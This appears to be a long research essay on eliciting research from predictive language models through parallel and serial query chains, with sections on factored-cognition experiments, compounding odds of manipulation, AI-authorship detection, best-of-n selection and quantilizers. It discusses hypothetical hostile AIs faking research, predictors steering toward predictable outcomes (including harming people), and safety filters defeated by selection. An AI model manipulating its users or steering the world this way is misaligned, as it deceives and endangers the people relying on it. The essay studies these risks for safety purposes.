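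For longer series, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that even slightly more steps let a transformer solve more problems. For instance, it can solve problems with n^1.01 steps that it can't solve with a number of steps proportional to n. Earlier results implied that n⁹ steps are better than n. The paper showed that if n^1.01 steps were no better than n, then n^1.02 would be no better than n^1.01, and so on. After about 800 repetitions, n⁹ steps would be no better than n, contradicting the earlier results.

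All these gains depend on steps that can use the results of earlier steps, so they don't carry over to parallel queries. Suppose a user sends a transformer many questions, the transformer answers each in a single pass, and one more pass combines the answers. The longest sequence of dependent operations is then only twice as long as in a single pass. If the number of questions grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the combined system can still only solve problems in TC⁰. Adding parallel queries lets the user examine more possibilities but doesn't allow a longer line of reasoning, which is the same limit that applied to the four successive discoveries.

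The reason to split a request is to keep the condition in each query plausible. Computing power isn't the reason, because in practice even a single query returns a long text in which the predictor can reason step by step. The theory does suggest asking for documents that show their working, such as a researcher's notebook, because a finished paper leaves out many of the steps that would help the predictor reach the result.

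Written steps can also help with knowledge. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from the fact that people and language models mostly meet facts in local clusters. Many texts mention France together with Paris, and many mention Paris together with its climate, but fewer connect the climate directly with the phrase "the capital of France". A model asked about the climate of France's capital is more likely to succeed if it first writes that the capital is Paris. If A affects C only through B, the calculation is:

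P(C given A) = sum over every possible B of P(B given A) × P(C given B)

The model can estimate both factors on the right from facts it has often seen together, even if it has never seen A with C. A user could do something similar with parallel queries by asking for one link from each of two fields and joining the links by hand. This only works if somebody can supply the middle fact. If nobody has discovered it, finding it is a separate research problem.

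### Experiments with people

The non-profit research organisation Ought helped test factored cognition on people. In the first experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both insight and code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

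One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. The relay took 12 hours of work for each problem solved, but many attempts ended early, since the average problem received only 72 minutes of work, or about seven turns. Goldhaber and Evans think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for beginners. They didn't make a rigorous comparison, and they note that players might have improved with practice.

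One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read it. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one problem and failed, probably because of an error in a single line of code. Nobody found the error, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program.

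The relay resembles a serial chain because each player saw the previous players' work. Ought's next experiment (2020) was closer to parallel queries. It tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert who had read it wrote a claim that was very probably true or very probably false, then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated whether it held. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

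The experiment used 49 claims and collected 2,722 judgements, with these results:

| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Separate steps linking the claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The top and bottom rows differ by only seven claims, and the lower two rows by two. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each row. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy for the full trees fell to 59%. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so the outcome depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. The experiment is weak evidence that the method works at all, and no good evidence that deeper trees work better.

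One false claim that judges accepted was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but this information was scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short quotation. In most of the false claims that got through, each step looked sound on its own, and judges also failed to notice that a piece of necessary evidence was missing.

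Both experiments used much smaller pieces than a chain of conditioned queries would. A predicted team with five years to work has time to read the problem and find its own bugs, so the relay's failure is poor evidence that such a team would fail. The user's position is more like that of Ought's judges, because a user who reads conclusions from a thousand predicted research projects will see only part of the evidence behind each one and may not notice what is missing.

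### Whether hard problems come apart

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the best-known case against factored cognition in a 2022 essay, which he called a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions rather than his considered view. His main evidence is that companies have strong reasons to divide difficult intellectual work among many people, yet do it badly, because coordination is scarce and the parts are hard to separate cleanly.

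One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows how to write contracts, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knows the law would write a better contract than the two could together. He has seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. People have had centuries to solve this problem and could have made a great deal of money by doing so, but he thinks they still have no general solution.

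Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as manufacturing on a production line. But he objects that a plan to solve alignment this way needs nearly every part of the problem to divide, and then every part of those parts. A single piece that nobody can split could stop the plan.

Another researcher agreed with him, based on experience with engineering teams. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and nobody will see this unless someone understands both. Replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

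Several people replied that human organisations are a poor guide. Much of economic theory attributes the inefficiency of firms to conflicts of interest between their members, and copies of one cooperative system might have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that even small companies whose staff wanted the same thing had trouble coordinating. People need to know how much their work is worth to others, and this is hard to find out even when everyone is honest.

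Wentworth was more receptive to a second reply. Teaching a good working method to every employee takes more effort as an organisation grows, but developers who use one model for every role only have to develop the method once. He accepted this as a real difference, and said that anyone relying on it should make it central to their proposal and test it.

A different reply is that dividing the search for a solution can help even if the solution has no separate parts. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was found this way. Its inventor first found systems that each had one desirable property, then systems that combined several, and finally one that had them all. The finished method has no components that correspond to those earlier steps.

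This is encouraging for parallel queries, which can investigate many partial versions of a problem without producing parts that fit together. Somebody still has to take the final step, though. If that step takes longer than one query can cover, the user has to do it in the real world, helped by having seen the partial solutions.

Wentworth's objection applies most strongly to trees of people who each work for minutes and see almost none of the whole task. He was more optimistic about simulated societies, and thought that many copies of himself would do well if they could form small teams, use discussion forums and offer rewards for solving problems. A predictor conditioned on a research community would be predicting the work of a similar group.

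The criticism still applies to the boundaries between queries. Two predicted communities might define their terms differently or make incompatible assumptions, and they can't talk to each other, so the user has to do all the coordination that Wentworth considers scarce. This favours a few large pieces with simple boundaries, and makes dividing the task into a thousand pieces less attractive than you would expect from the number of researcher-years.

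Recent systems have put language models in the roles that people played in Ought's experiments. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) checks a claim by having one set of models build a tree of supporting and attacking arguments and a separate model judge between them. This closely resembles Ought's design, except that models fill every role.

*ARGORA* (2026) describes a system that combines arguments from several model "experts". When the experts initially disagreed, the system moved them to the right answer more often than it introduced new errors. It can also remove an argument and recalculate the result to show whether the conclusion depended on that argument. A user combining the answers to many queries could use a similar check to find the few answers that deserve the closest reading.

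This is evidence that models can benefit from splitting an argument into parts and recombining them. It is only indirect evidence for chaining, because these systems judge claims and answer set questions, while chaining needs original research. Chaining also has to keep the predictor from attributing an answer to a hostile AI, which these systems don't have to do.

### When the best division for the model isn't a human one

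A way of dividing a problem that works well for people may work badly for a model. A person might need help with a long calculation but not with noticing that two diagrams show the same object, while a model might need the opposite. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem for step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to choose sub-problems that are easier for it than the original question. A model that predicts a human author will divide the work as that human would, and may do worse than a model that was free to divide it in the way easiest for itself.

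The first of two proposed remedies is to ask for a human, or a group of humans, whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's. People vary a lot, so some might come close. But the better the match, the more the description also fits an AI, and the predictor may then predict an AI author. Suppose it assigns odds of 1 to 99 that an AI wrote a certain research plan, and the way the plan divides the work is 20 times more likely from an AI than from a person. The odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. That AI would not necessarily be hostile, but the user wanted a human's work.

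The second remedy is to predict a human whose job is to divide problems for an AI. This gives the predictor no particular reason to doubt that the author is human, but it implies that the author's world contains capable AI systems, which raises the chance that one of them influenced the text. Hubinger and colleagues think this is potentially less bad than the first remedy, but they consider the overall problem serious.

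Parallel queries partly solve this problem, because the real user can divide the task. The user can find out by trial which kinds of question the predictor handles well and split the project accordingly, and no predicted person needs to know why it was split that way. Within each answer, however, the predicted author still has to break the work down further, and will do it in the way that suits a human.

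## Passing results from one query to the next

Parallel queries can't solve a problem that needs several discoveries in a row, so the next step is to give each query the results of the one before. Four such queries, each covering five years, would give twenty years of successive work, and none would be about a date more than five years away.

Jermyn had already warned against carrying research back from the future, and Hubinger and colleagues stated the objection more generally. A year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so when the user feeds an answer into the next query, the new condition is less plausible than the one that produced the answer. Each further round lowers the plausibility again.

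### How the odds compound

The innocent explanation, that people made the advances, becomes less probable with each result because every unlikely advance requires separate luck. A hostile AI that already exists could have faked all of them, so going from five advances to six barely lowers the probability of that explanation. As the number of advances grows, the probability of the innocent explanation therefore falls towards that of the hostile one.

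In the earlier example of six stages with a plausibility of 0.1 each, the prior odds were one in a million and six separate queries had a total risk of 0.006%. If each query instead contains all the earlier results, the odds of manipulation grow tenfold at every stage:

| Stage | Plausibility of everything in the condition | Odds of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
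| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Even |

Carrying every result forward cancels the benefit of splitting, because the last query is then as dangerous as asking for everything at once. The user has also run the risk of the five queries before it. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one manipulative answer is about 55%, compared with 50% for a single joint query.

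The table also leaves out the penalty for work that appears overnight. If this penalty made the condition another ten times less plausible for each answer carried forward, the odds in favour of manipulation would reach 1 to 10 at the third query and 10 to 1 at the fourth.

Feeding a predictor its own earlier output doesn't, on average, raise the probability it assigns to manipulation. The text was sampled from the predictor's own distribution, so some drafts raise that probability, others lower it, and the changes cancel out. The probability rises because the user changes the condition between queries, by requiring another success or moving the work to an earlier date. Without either change, the chain is effectively one long query split into parts. That avoids the compounding, but each part extends the predicted period by five years, which gives a hostile AI five more years in which to arise.

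The user could limit the damage by carrying forward only the most recent answers. With independent draws, the six-stage example gives these figures:

| Earlier answers in each condition | Odds of manipulation at the last query | Risk across the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100,000 | 0.006% |
| The latest one | 1 to 10,000 | 0.05% |
| The latest two | 1 to 1,000 | 0.4% |
| The latest three | 1 to 100 | 3% |
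| The latest four | 1 to 10 | 18% |
| All five | Even | 55% |

A chain that carries one answer at a time looks acceptable on these figures, but the latest answer usually reveals the earlier ones. A paper on the fourth discovery will use the third, which relied on the second, so the predictor may have to account for all four even if the user shows it only the fourth.

The same arithmetic explains why Hubinger and colleagues think the objection rules out most factored cognition. If each predicted helper in a tree reads two answers from the level below, a helper on the third level reads two answers that rest on four more. If each answer contains a finding with a plausibility of 0.1, the six findings have a joint plausibility of one in a million. That is already the floor, and the trees people hope to build might have ten or twenty levels.

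james.lucassen and evhub leave the option open. If a long run of uninterrupted thought is important and very unlikely to happen by itself, they say, it might be worth stringing queries end to end, "somehow" inserting the conclusions of one into the next. They see this as accepting more risk of manipulation in exchange for less risk of running out of time. They don't say how the insertion would work.

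### When the predictor guesses the true source

The compounding can't go on forever. After enough rounds, the predictor should correctly infer that the research came from a predictor like itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this inference dangerous because the predictor might predict that such a system is most likely misaligned, and then continue the text as a misaligned system would.

Suppose that at the sixth stage the predictor gives a probability of one in 10,000 to the explanation that people got the work from another predictor. The innocent and staged explanations each have a probability of one in a million, so the new explanation accounts for about 98% of the total probability. The chance that a hostile AI staged everything falls from 50% to about 1%. But if the predictor also gives such systems a one in ten chance of being misaligned, this adds nearly 10 percentage points, bringing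 the total risk to about 11%. The true explanation makes the chain several times safer, but the risk is still far above the 0.006% for separate queries.

It also creates a problem of self-reference. If a predictor treats a text as its own output, whatever it writes next correctly predicts what it would write next. The evidence then no longer favours one answer over another, and it is very hard to guarantee anything about the output.

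How soon this happens depends on whether the predictor is better at producing realistic text or at spotting fakes. Hubinger and colleagues expect spotting fakes to be easier, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anybody with a computer can check that two numbers multiply to give a certain 617-digit number, but finding the two numbers is much harder. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that users can keep a strong predictor from detecting fakes. They would prefer a predictor that identifies where the text came from but still predicts what would follow if the text had appeared on the internet. Developers have a commercial reason to aim for this, since a model that accepts any continuation of its own text isn't very useful.

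There is less commercial pressure to fix predictions that come true because somebody acted on them. In one example from the paper, a model forecasts that a share price will fall, people sell, and the price falls. Something similar could happen in a chain if an early answer reports that a line of research failed, and the researchers in the next answer read this and don't pursue it. The forecast would look correct whether or not the research was promising.

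A predictor might also choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. Suppose its first answer could be an open-ended research plan, with a probability of 50%, or a dull table of values, with a probability of 1%. The plan has a hundred equally likely sequels and the table has only one, so the plan followed by any particular sequel has a probability of 0.5%, while the table followed by its sequel has a probability of 1%. A predictor that chose the most likely answer at each step would pick the plan, but one that chose the most likely whole chain would pick the table.

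Ordinary pre-training neither rewards nor penalises this kind of planning ahead, because the model's outputs never affect the text it learns from. Hubinger and colleagues think a more agent-like model might plan ahead. Even a model that cared only about its current prediction might do so if it was unsure which query in the chain it was answering. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) had already suggested that a model that plans ahead might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict. In the worst case, the model would steer towards a world that is easy to predict, which could mean killing people, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

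LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the organisation's design for a predictor without goals. It proposes a rule called consequence-invariance, under which the training signal may not depend on the effects of the model's outputs. A footballer asked to forecast a match could predict defeat and then play badly to make the forecast correct, but training under this rule gives a model no incentive to influence outcomes in this way. It is less clear how the model will behave in a serial chain, where its outputs affect its later inputs. Hubinger and colleagues had considered a similar property and were unsure whether realistic training would produce it.

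They also considered conditioning on a world where nobody reads the predictor's output. People would commit to ignoring it whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, and the user would include that result in the condition. In a serial chain, this makes the original problem worse. The research in the condition really came from the predictor, but if nobody reads the predictor's output, the research must have come from somewhere else. Replying to a reader, Jermyn acknowledged that forbidding the model to predict itself prevents self-fulfilling answers but makes it hard to bring in future research without making a malicious AI its most likely source.

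### Passing results through people

People could check an answer and publish it before anyone builds on it. A later predictor's training data would then include the real record of the result, along with the reviews, replications and arguments that followed, so the user would no longer have to invent a condition. The record would also contain an innocent explanation for the result, which is that people consulted a predictor and checked its answer. If this had become a normal way to do research, the result might be quite plausible. A hostile AI could still have faked the record, but the innocent explanation would no longer require an extraordinary run of luck.

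The main drawback is that checking takes time. If people took a year to check five years of predicted research, four rounds would still produce twenty years of research in four years. But some results need experiments that nobody can speed up, and the checkers have to read each answer, which could be disastrous if the answer is manipulative. A subtle flaw that they missed would also enter the training data of every later predictor.

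Publishing strange results also affects later queries. Hubinger and colleagues warn that each unusual action people take on a predictor's advice is a sign that something bizarre is happening, so later predictors will assign slightly more probability to manipulation. They call this burning the "weirdness commons", and they recommend taking a few actions with broad effects rather than many with narrow ones. A chain that published hundreds of surprising papers would make later conditions less plausible.

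The user can make the next query less unlikely by leaving the earlier answer out of it and using that answer only to ask a better question. Jermyn explicitly allows this, since the predictor doesn't have to account for where the first answer came from. Suppose a field has a hundred possible approaches and an earlier answer shows which one works. The user can ask for the work of a team that happens to try that approach first, which spares the team up to 99 failures. If the team would otherwise have chosen at random, this condition has a plausibility of one in 100. It would raise the odds of manipulation from a prior of one in a million to 1 to 10,000.

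The team still has to repeat the successful work, so this method suits results that are hard to find but quick to reproduce. If a discovery takes four years even for people who know where to look, a five-year query leaves one year for anything new. The hints can also add up. A question about why a certain theorem fails in five dimensions reveals that somebody has stated the theorem, and a long series of such questions could reveal most of the research the user was trying to leave out.

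### Changing what the predictor reads or learns

One could also show each query only a small fragment of the earlier work. In 2016, Christiano proposed something similar called security amplification, which uses many calls to a system to build one that is harder to attack. In one of his imagined cases, a system fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". To protect it, some copies each read a single word and others receive only abstract descriptions, such as a claim that some person lacks some property, so no copy reads the whole phrase. An attacker would have to create a situation in which the system was likely to produce the phrase by itself, which should be harder than sending it.

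Splitting a result into fragments could help a chain in two ways. A manipulative text might lose its effect when no query contains all of it, and a single lemma may be plausible as today's work even if the full proof is not. If a result with a plausibility of one in 100,000 splits into five independent fragments at one in ten each, a query that contains one fragment has odds of 1 to 100,000 instead of 1 to 10.

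However, a serial chain is meant to let later work build on earlier work, and a predicted researcher who has only one lemma can't build on the whole proof. Ought's judges had a similar problem when they accepted false claims because the evidence against those claims was elsewhere in the review. A fragment in unfamiliar notation may also reveal that the rest exists. Christiano was unsure whether people could process information in such small pieces, and later added a note that the method can't work on its own. One reader objected that an organisation may not behave well even if its members do.

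LawZero would instead have the predictor take a statement and return the probability that it is true. Before training, a process called contextualization presents measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics as facts. It presents everything else as a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place, and the predictor has to estimate whether the source was right.

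A user of such a system could feed back an answer as a claim by a stated source, by specifying that on a certain date a predictor produced a document claiming that a certain method works. That statement is true and unsurprising, so it gives no reason to suspect a hostile AI. This approach also separates whether a result is true from whether someone has just found it, which an ordinary condition mixes together. For example, a theorem may well be true even if it is very unlikely that somebody proved it last night. With an ordinary predictor, the user can only supply the proof as a document and leave the predictor to infer how it came to exist.

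The drawback is that the claim is only as credible as its source. If the predictor assigns the earlier document little credibility, the next step has little to build on. LawZero's predictor also returns probabilities, not research papers, and the design leaves written explanations to a separate component. The same label might not help an ordinary language model much, because a model told that an AI wrote the last passage is likely to predict what an AI would write next. LawZero says that its assumptions still need empirical stress-testing.

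Christiano's imitative amplification repeatedly trains a model on the answers a person gives with its help, so earlier results go into the model's training instead of its prompt. According to Hubinger, a model with unlimited data, computing power and training time would end up answering like a vast tree of people consulting one another. No query would have to present earlier results as a surprising event, because the model would already have learned them.

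Training on AI-written text again makes the model more likely to predict an AI, including itself. Hubinger and colleagues see some hope if the model predicts what the training will eventually produce, because the developers would have got that anyway and the prediction only speeds things up. This reasoning fails if the model predicts anything else, such as a hostile AI pretending to take part. Later models that tried to predict the outcome would then predict that AI too, so one bad step could corrupt the whole process.

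Early guesses could also change where the process ends up. If people always split a question into strictly easier ones, without loops, there should in theory be only one possible end point. But people won't always manage this, and developers can train only to a limited depth. Several end points may then be possible, and the early models' guesses could determine which one the process reaches.

### Whether language models notice AI-written text

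The objection to serial chains assumes that a predictor can tell when a text has an unusual origin and will change its predictions as a result. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on parts of this assumption, but most used models that developers had trained to do more than predict.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that models had very little ability to recognize their own writing. They had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model then had to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, they averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering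 "no".

On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. The researchers read the written reasoning of four models, which often associated high-quality text with a few leading model families. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models asked to find their own answer instead chose the one they thought was best. These results are some evidence that models use quality as a clue to authorship. But every candidate author was an AI, so they don't show that unusually good research would make a model switch its guess from a human author to an AI one.

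Newer models are much better at recognising AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested 72 models released since July 2024. Given one document at a time, each model judged whether the ideas came from a person or an AI, and made a separate judgement about the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 91% of the time. Across 61 of the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability, so a predictor strong enough to do valuable research would probably also be good at recognising AI text.

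The same work suggests that it would be hard to disguise an answer before feeding it back:

- Rewriting may not be enough. When people had written stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time. Other leading closed models ranged from 30% to 80%.
- A false date may not help either. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models changed at most four of their verdicts on either question, no more than when they repeated the test with nothing changed.
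- Forging a known author is risky. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public.

These models were explicitly looking for an author, whereas a predictor in a chain just continues the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. For the first, they used harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that the model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's own turn and asked whether it had written all of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was, with no false alarms. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

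They also took existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns. When asked directly, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 at telling original turns from replacements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked only to continue the conversation, models almost never mentioned the replacement. This suggests that a model may not mention foreign text even when it can recognise it. However, in the first experiment models often drifted back to their usual preference without saying anything was wrong, so silence doesn't show that the text's origin had no effect.

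Some of the detection relied on superficial clues. Hidden formatting tags gave away certain turns, and removing the tags changed the results considerably. Wang and colleagues also found that some models were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. This also suggests that quality affects judgements of authorship, though the question was again which AI did the work.

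*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) makes the comparison most relevant to the self-reference problem, between finished models and pure predictors. Five finished models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every one was more certain of the next word when it read its own answers. The pre-trained version of one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, read the same texts and showed no such difference.

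The researchers also followed the effect through the training of another model, OLMo-3 32B. The pre-trained version was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. The difference appeared after the first stage of further training and grew later. Similarly, *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that an earlier study found that the finished version of a smaller Llama model could recognise its own text, while the pre-trained version did poorly.

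This is mildly encouraging for a chain that uses a pure predictor, since self-recognition seems to come mainly from training that such a predictor wouldn't have. But the measure would miss any recognition that didn't change the model's certainty, and G. and Lindsey note that their models were well behind the frontier. The effect was absent in the smallest finished models and strongest in the largest. The main objection also requires only that the predictor suspect some AI was involved, not that it recognise itself.

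One result did apply to the pre-trained model. When the researchers made Llama-3.1-70B favour its most likely words, its predictions became steadily more certain as it continued its own text. Their certainty stayed about the same when it drew words according to their predicted probabilities. A chain could therefore drift towards predictable text without any model planning it. A user can reduce this drift by not always taking the most likely continuation.

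None of these experiments measured whether a model assigns a higher probability to an AI author as the results become less plausible. A direct test would give a pre-trained model the same research notes, described first as a year's work and then as a night's work, add further results one at a time, and record that probability at each step. A steady rise would support the compounding argument. If the probability levelled off, the next step would be to find out what kind of AI the model was predicting as the author.

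## Choosing among several answers at each step

A user can also improve a chain without changing its prompts, by drawing several answers to each query and keeping the best. This selection is itself a condition on the answer, so keeping every prompt ordinary doesn't make the chain safe. A user who keeps the best of 1,000 answers has in effect asked for an answer that the predictor would produce only about one time in 1,000.

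### How selection acts as a condition

Suppose a prompt gives one-in-a-million prior odds of manipulation, and text by a hostile AI would always get the top score. Among 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one is manipulative, and therefore gets chosen, is about one in 1,000. By the formula a / x, a written condition with a plausibility of one in 1,000 would give the same odds.

The two effects multiply. If the prompt's condition has a plausibility of one in ten and the user keeps the best of 100 answers, the result can again be as unlikely as one in 1,000. A reviewer can therefore calculate the worst case by dividing each condition's plausibility by the number of answers drawn. That number includes answers rejected informally, as when a user regenerates an answer until it reads well or tries twenty prompts and reports the one that worked.

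A written condition changes what the predictor infers about the world, whereas selection only changes which of its answers the user keeps. Selection lets a user impose conditions that no document could express, such as that a program runs in under a second. But selecting for a one-in-a-million condition takes about a million queries, while writing it takes one.

Statisticians have long used selection methods to sample from conditioned distributions. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these methods to language models. In rejection sampling, a program draws complete texts and keeps those that pass a test. In importance sampling, the program scores each text and picks one with probability proportional to its score. As the number of draws grows, the chance of picking a given text becomes proportional to its original probability times its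 score.

### What a chain does without selection

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners in which nobody selects which answers to pass on. Each learner hears some utterances from the previous learner, infers which language produced them, and then speaks to the next learner. All the learners start with the same prior probabilities for the possible languages, update them by Bayes' rule, and pick a language at random according to the updated probabilities. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke.

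The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's language follows the prior. The next learner then hears each possible set of utterances, d, exactly as often as it would have expected before hearing anything. Averaging the updated probability of a language h over those utterances gives back the prior:

sum over every possible d of P(h given d) × P(d) = P(h)

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there, and a standard theorem about such chains shows that it reaches the prior from any starting point.

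Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the model with two languages. Suppose, using invented figures, that learners give language A a prior probability of 80% and language B 20%, and that the two languages differ on every object. Speakers make a mistake one time in ten, and each learner hears one utterance. If the first speaker uses B, the probability that a learner speaks A is 37% after one generation, 57% after two, 77% after five and 80% after ten.

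In a serial chain, B might be a promising but unusual line of research. The next few answers would often continue it, but the chain would soon return to the usual methods. The theorem applies if each query contains only the latest answer and nothing new from the world. It also implies a limit on the danger, because the share of answers that the predictor attributes to a hostile AI would drift towards its prior value too. Without selection, such a chain ends up no more useful or dangerous than ordinary queries.

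The result assumes that the learners share a prior and a learning rule, and that they are right about how the previous learner produces utterances. A predictor that treated its own earlier answer as the work of human experts would violate the last assumption. The chain must also be able to move between languages, because if learners passed on both languages perfectly, the first speaker's language would last forever.

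The outcome also changes if learners choose the most probable language instead of sampling. With the figures above, they would end up speaking each language half the time. If speakers made mistakes 30% of the time, everyone would end up speaking A, because one utterance could never outweigh the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome in this case depends on the amount and accuracy of the data passed on. Something similar may have happened to the Llama model that grew more certain when it favoured its most likely words, but G. and Lindsey measured its certainty, not whether its ideas returned to the usual ones.

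### Reaching an unlikely result in stages

To keep a chain from drifting back, the user can select at every step. Suppose a successful answer, A, has to pass six tests in order, and let A₁ mean passing the first test, A₂ passing the first two, and so on up to A₆, which is the same as A. The product rule of probability gives:

P(A) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₆ given A₅)

If each factor is one in ten, P(A) is one in a million, so a user who draws complete answers needs about a million of them for each success.

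Multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events, needs far fewer draws. The user draws 100 versions of the first stage, and about ten pass. The user makes ten copies of each of these and continues every copy separately through the second stage, where about ten of the 100 pass again. After six stages, the user has drawn 600 pieces, each one stage long, and has about ten complete successes, or about 60 pieces per success.

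Almost all of the saving comes from reusing partial successes. A user who abandoned each attempt at its first failure but restarted from the beginning would still need about 1.1 million pieces for one success.

However, the outcome is as improbable as before. Researchers use multilevel splitting to measure how rare an event is, by multiplying the survival rates. Here ten out of 100 survive at each of six steps, so the outcome has a probability of one in a million.

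Carrying forward several drafts that pass the first test is important because some are more promising than others. Suppose half of them have a 19% chance of passing the second test and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%. But a user who picked one draft and kept trying would need about five attempts with a good draft and 100 with a poor one, or 53 on average. If the user carries many drafts forward, the good ones produce more of the later drafts and the poor ones drop out.

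Grand and colleagues use a version of this called sequential Monte Carlo. Their system extends many partial texts at once, updates each one's score, drops the low-scoring texts and copies the high-scoring ones. In one example, a sentence had to contain the word "Glasgow" at a fixed position. The system dropped a draft that began "The year begins" because that opening made "Glasgow" very unlikely there. GPT-4o wrote the search programs, and a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, proposed the text. Together, the two models matched and sometimes beat much larger models, including OpenAI's o1, on writing tasks with strict constraints. Those tasks suit the method because a program can check the constraints as the text grows.

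### How much selection can raise the risk

Let ε be the probability that a single answer is bad, for whatever reason. The best of n answers can be bad only if at least one of the n is bad, which has probability at most nε, so selection raises the risk at most n-fold. This covers only the risk from the answer the user keeps, so here too a program should do the scoring and nobody should read the rejected answers.

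In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied how close the risk comes to this limit. In the systems they analyse, a safety filter removes some answers and a second model picks the highest-scoring one that remains. If the bad answers that get through always outscore the good ones, the risk equals the chance that at least one of n independent queries goes wrong. At a bad-answer rate of 1%, that is 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. A filter's average error rate can therefore make it look much safer than it is, because picking the highest score favours the rare answers where both the filter and the score are wrong.

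In less extreme cases, the risk depends on whether good or bad answers are more common at very high scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that if bad answers dominate there, the probability of picking one approaches 1 as n grows. Their bounds also imply that it falls towards zero if good answers dominate. If the scores are unrelated to whether an answer is bad, selection leaves the risk at ε, and the n-fold limit is very loose. A user who worries about manipulation can't assume the scores are unrelated, because a hostile AI would have a strong incentive to write text that scores well.

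One way to reduce the risk is to avoid always choosing the answer that seems best. MIRI, the AI safety research institute where Jessica Taylor worked, summarises her quantilizer in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by how good they seem, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the original distribution. Choosing from the top 1% raises this limit to 100 times. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

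For a predictor, the distribution of ordinary actions is the set of answers it would give to a mild prompt. If a user draws 1,000 answers and keeps the best one, the risk can be 1,000 times ε. Choosing at random from the best 100 limits the risk to ten times ε, and may lower quality only slightly because the answer still comes from the top tenth. Keeping the best of ten draws has the same limit but gives a worse answer on average, at the 91st percentile compared with the 95th for a random choice from the best 100.

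The guarantee depends on how good the original distribution is. *When to use quantilization* explains that a score may omit some possible failures, but the method assumes that the people being imitated don't often make those mistakes. If a prompt's condition is close to the plausibility floor, manipulation is already common among the answers, and a tenfold limit offers no protection.

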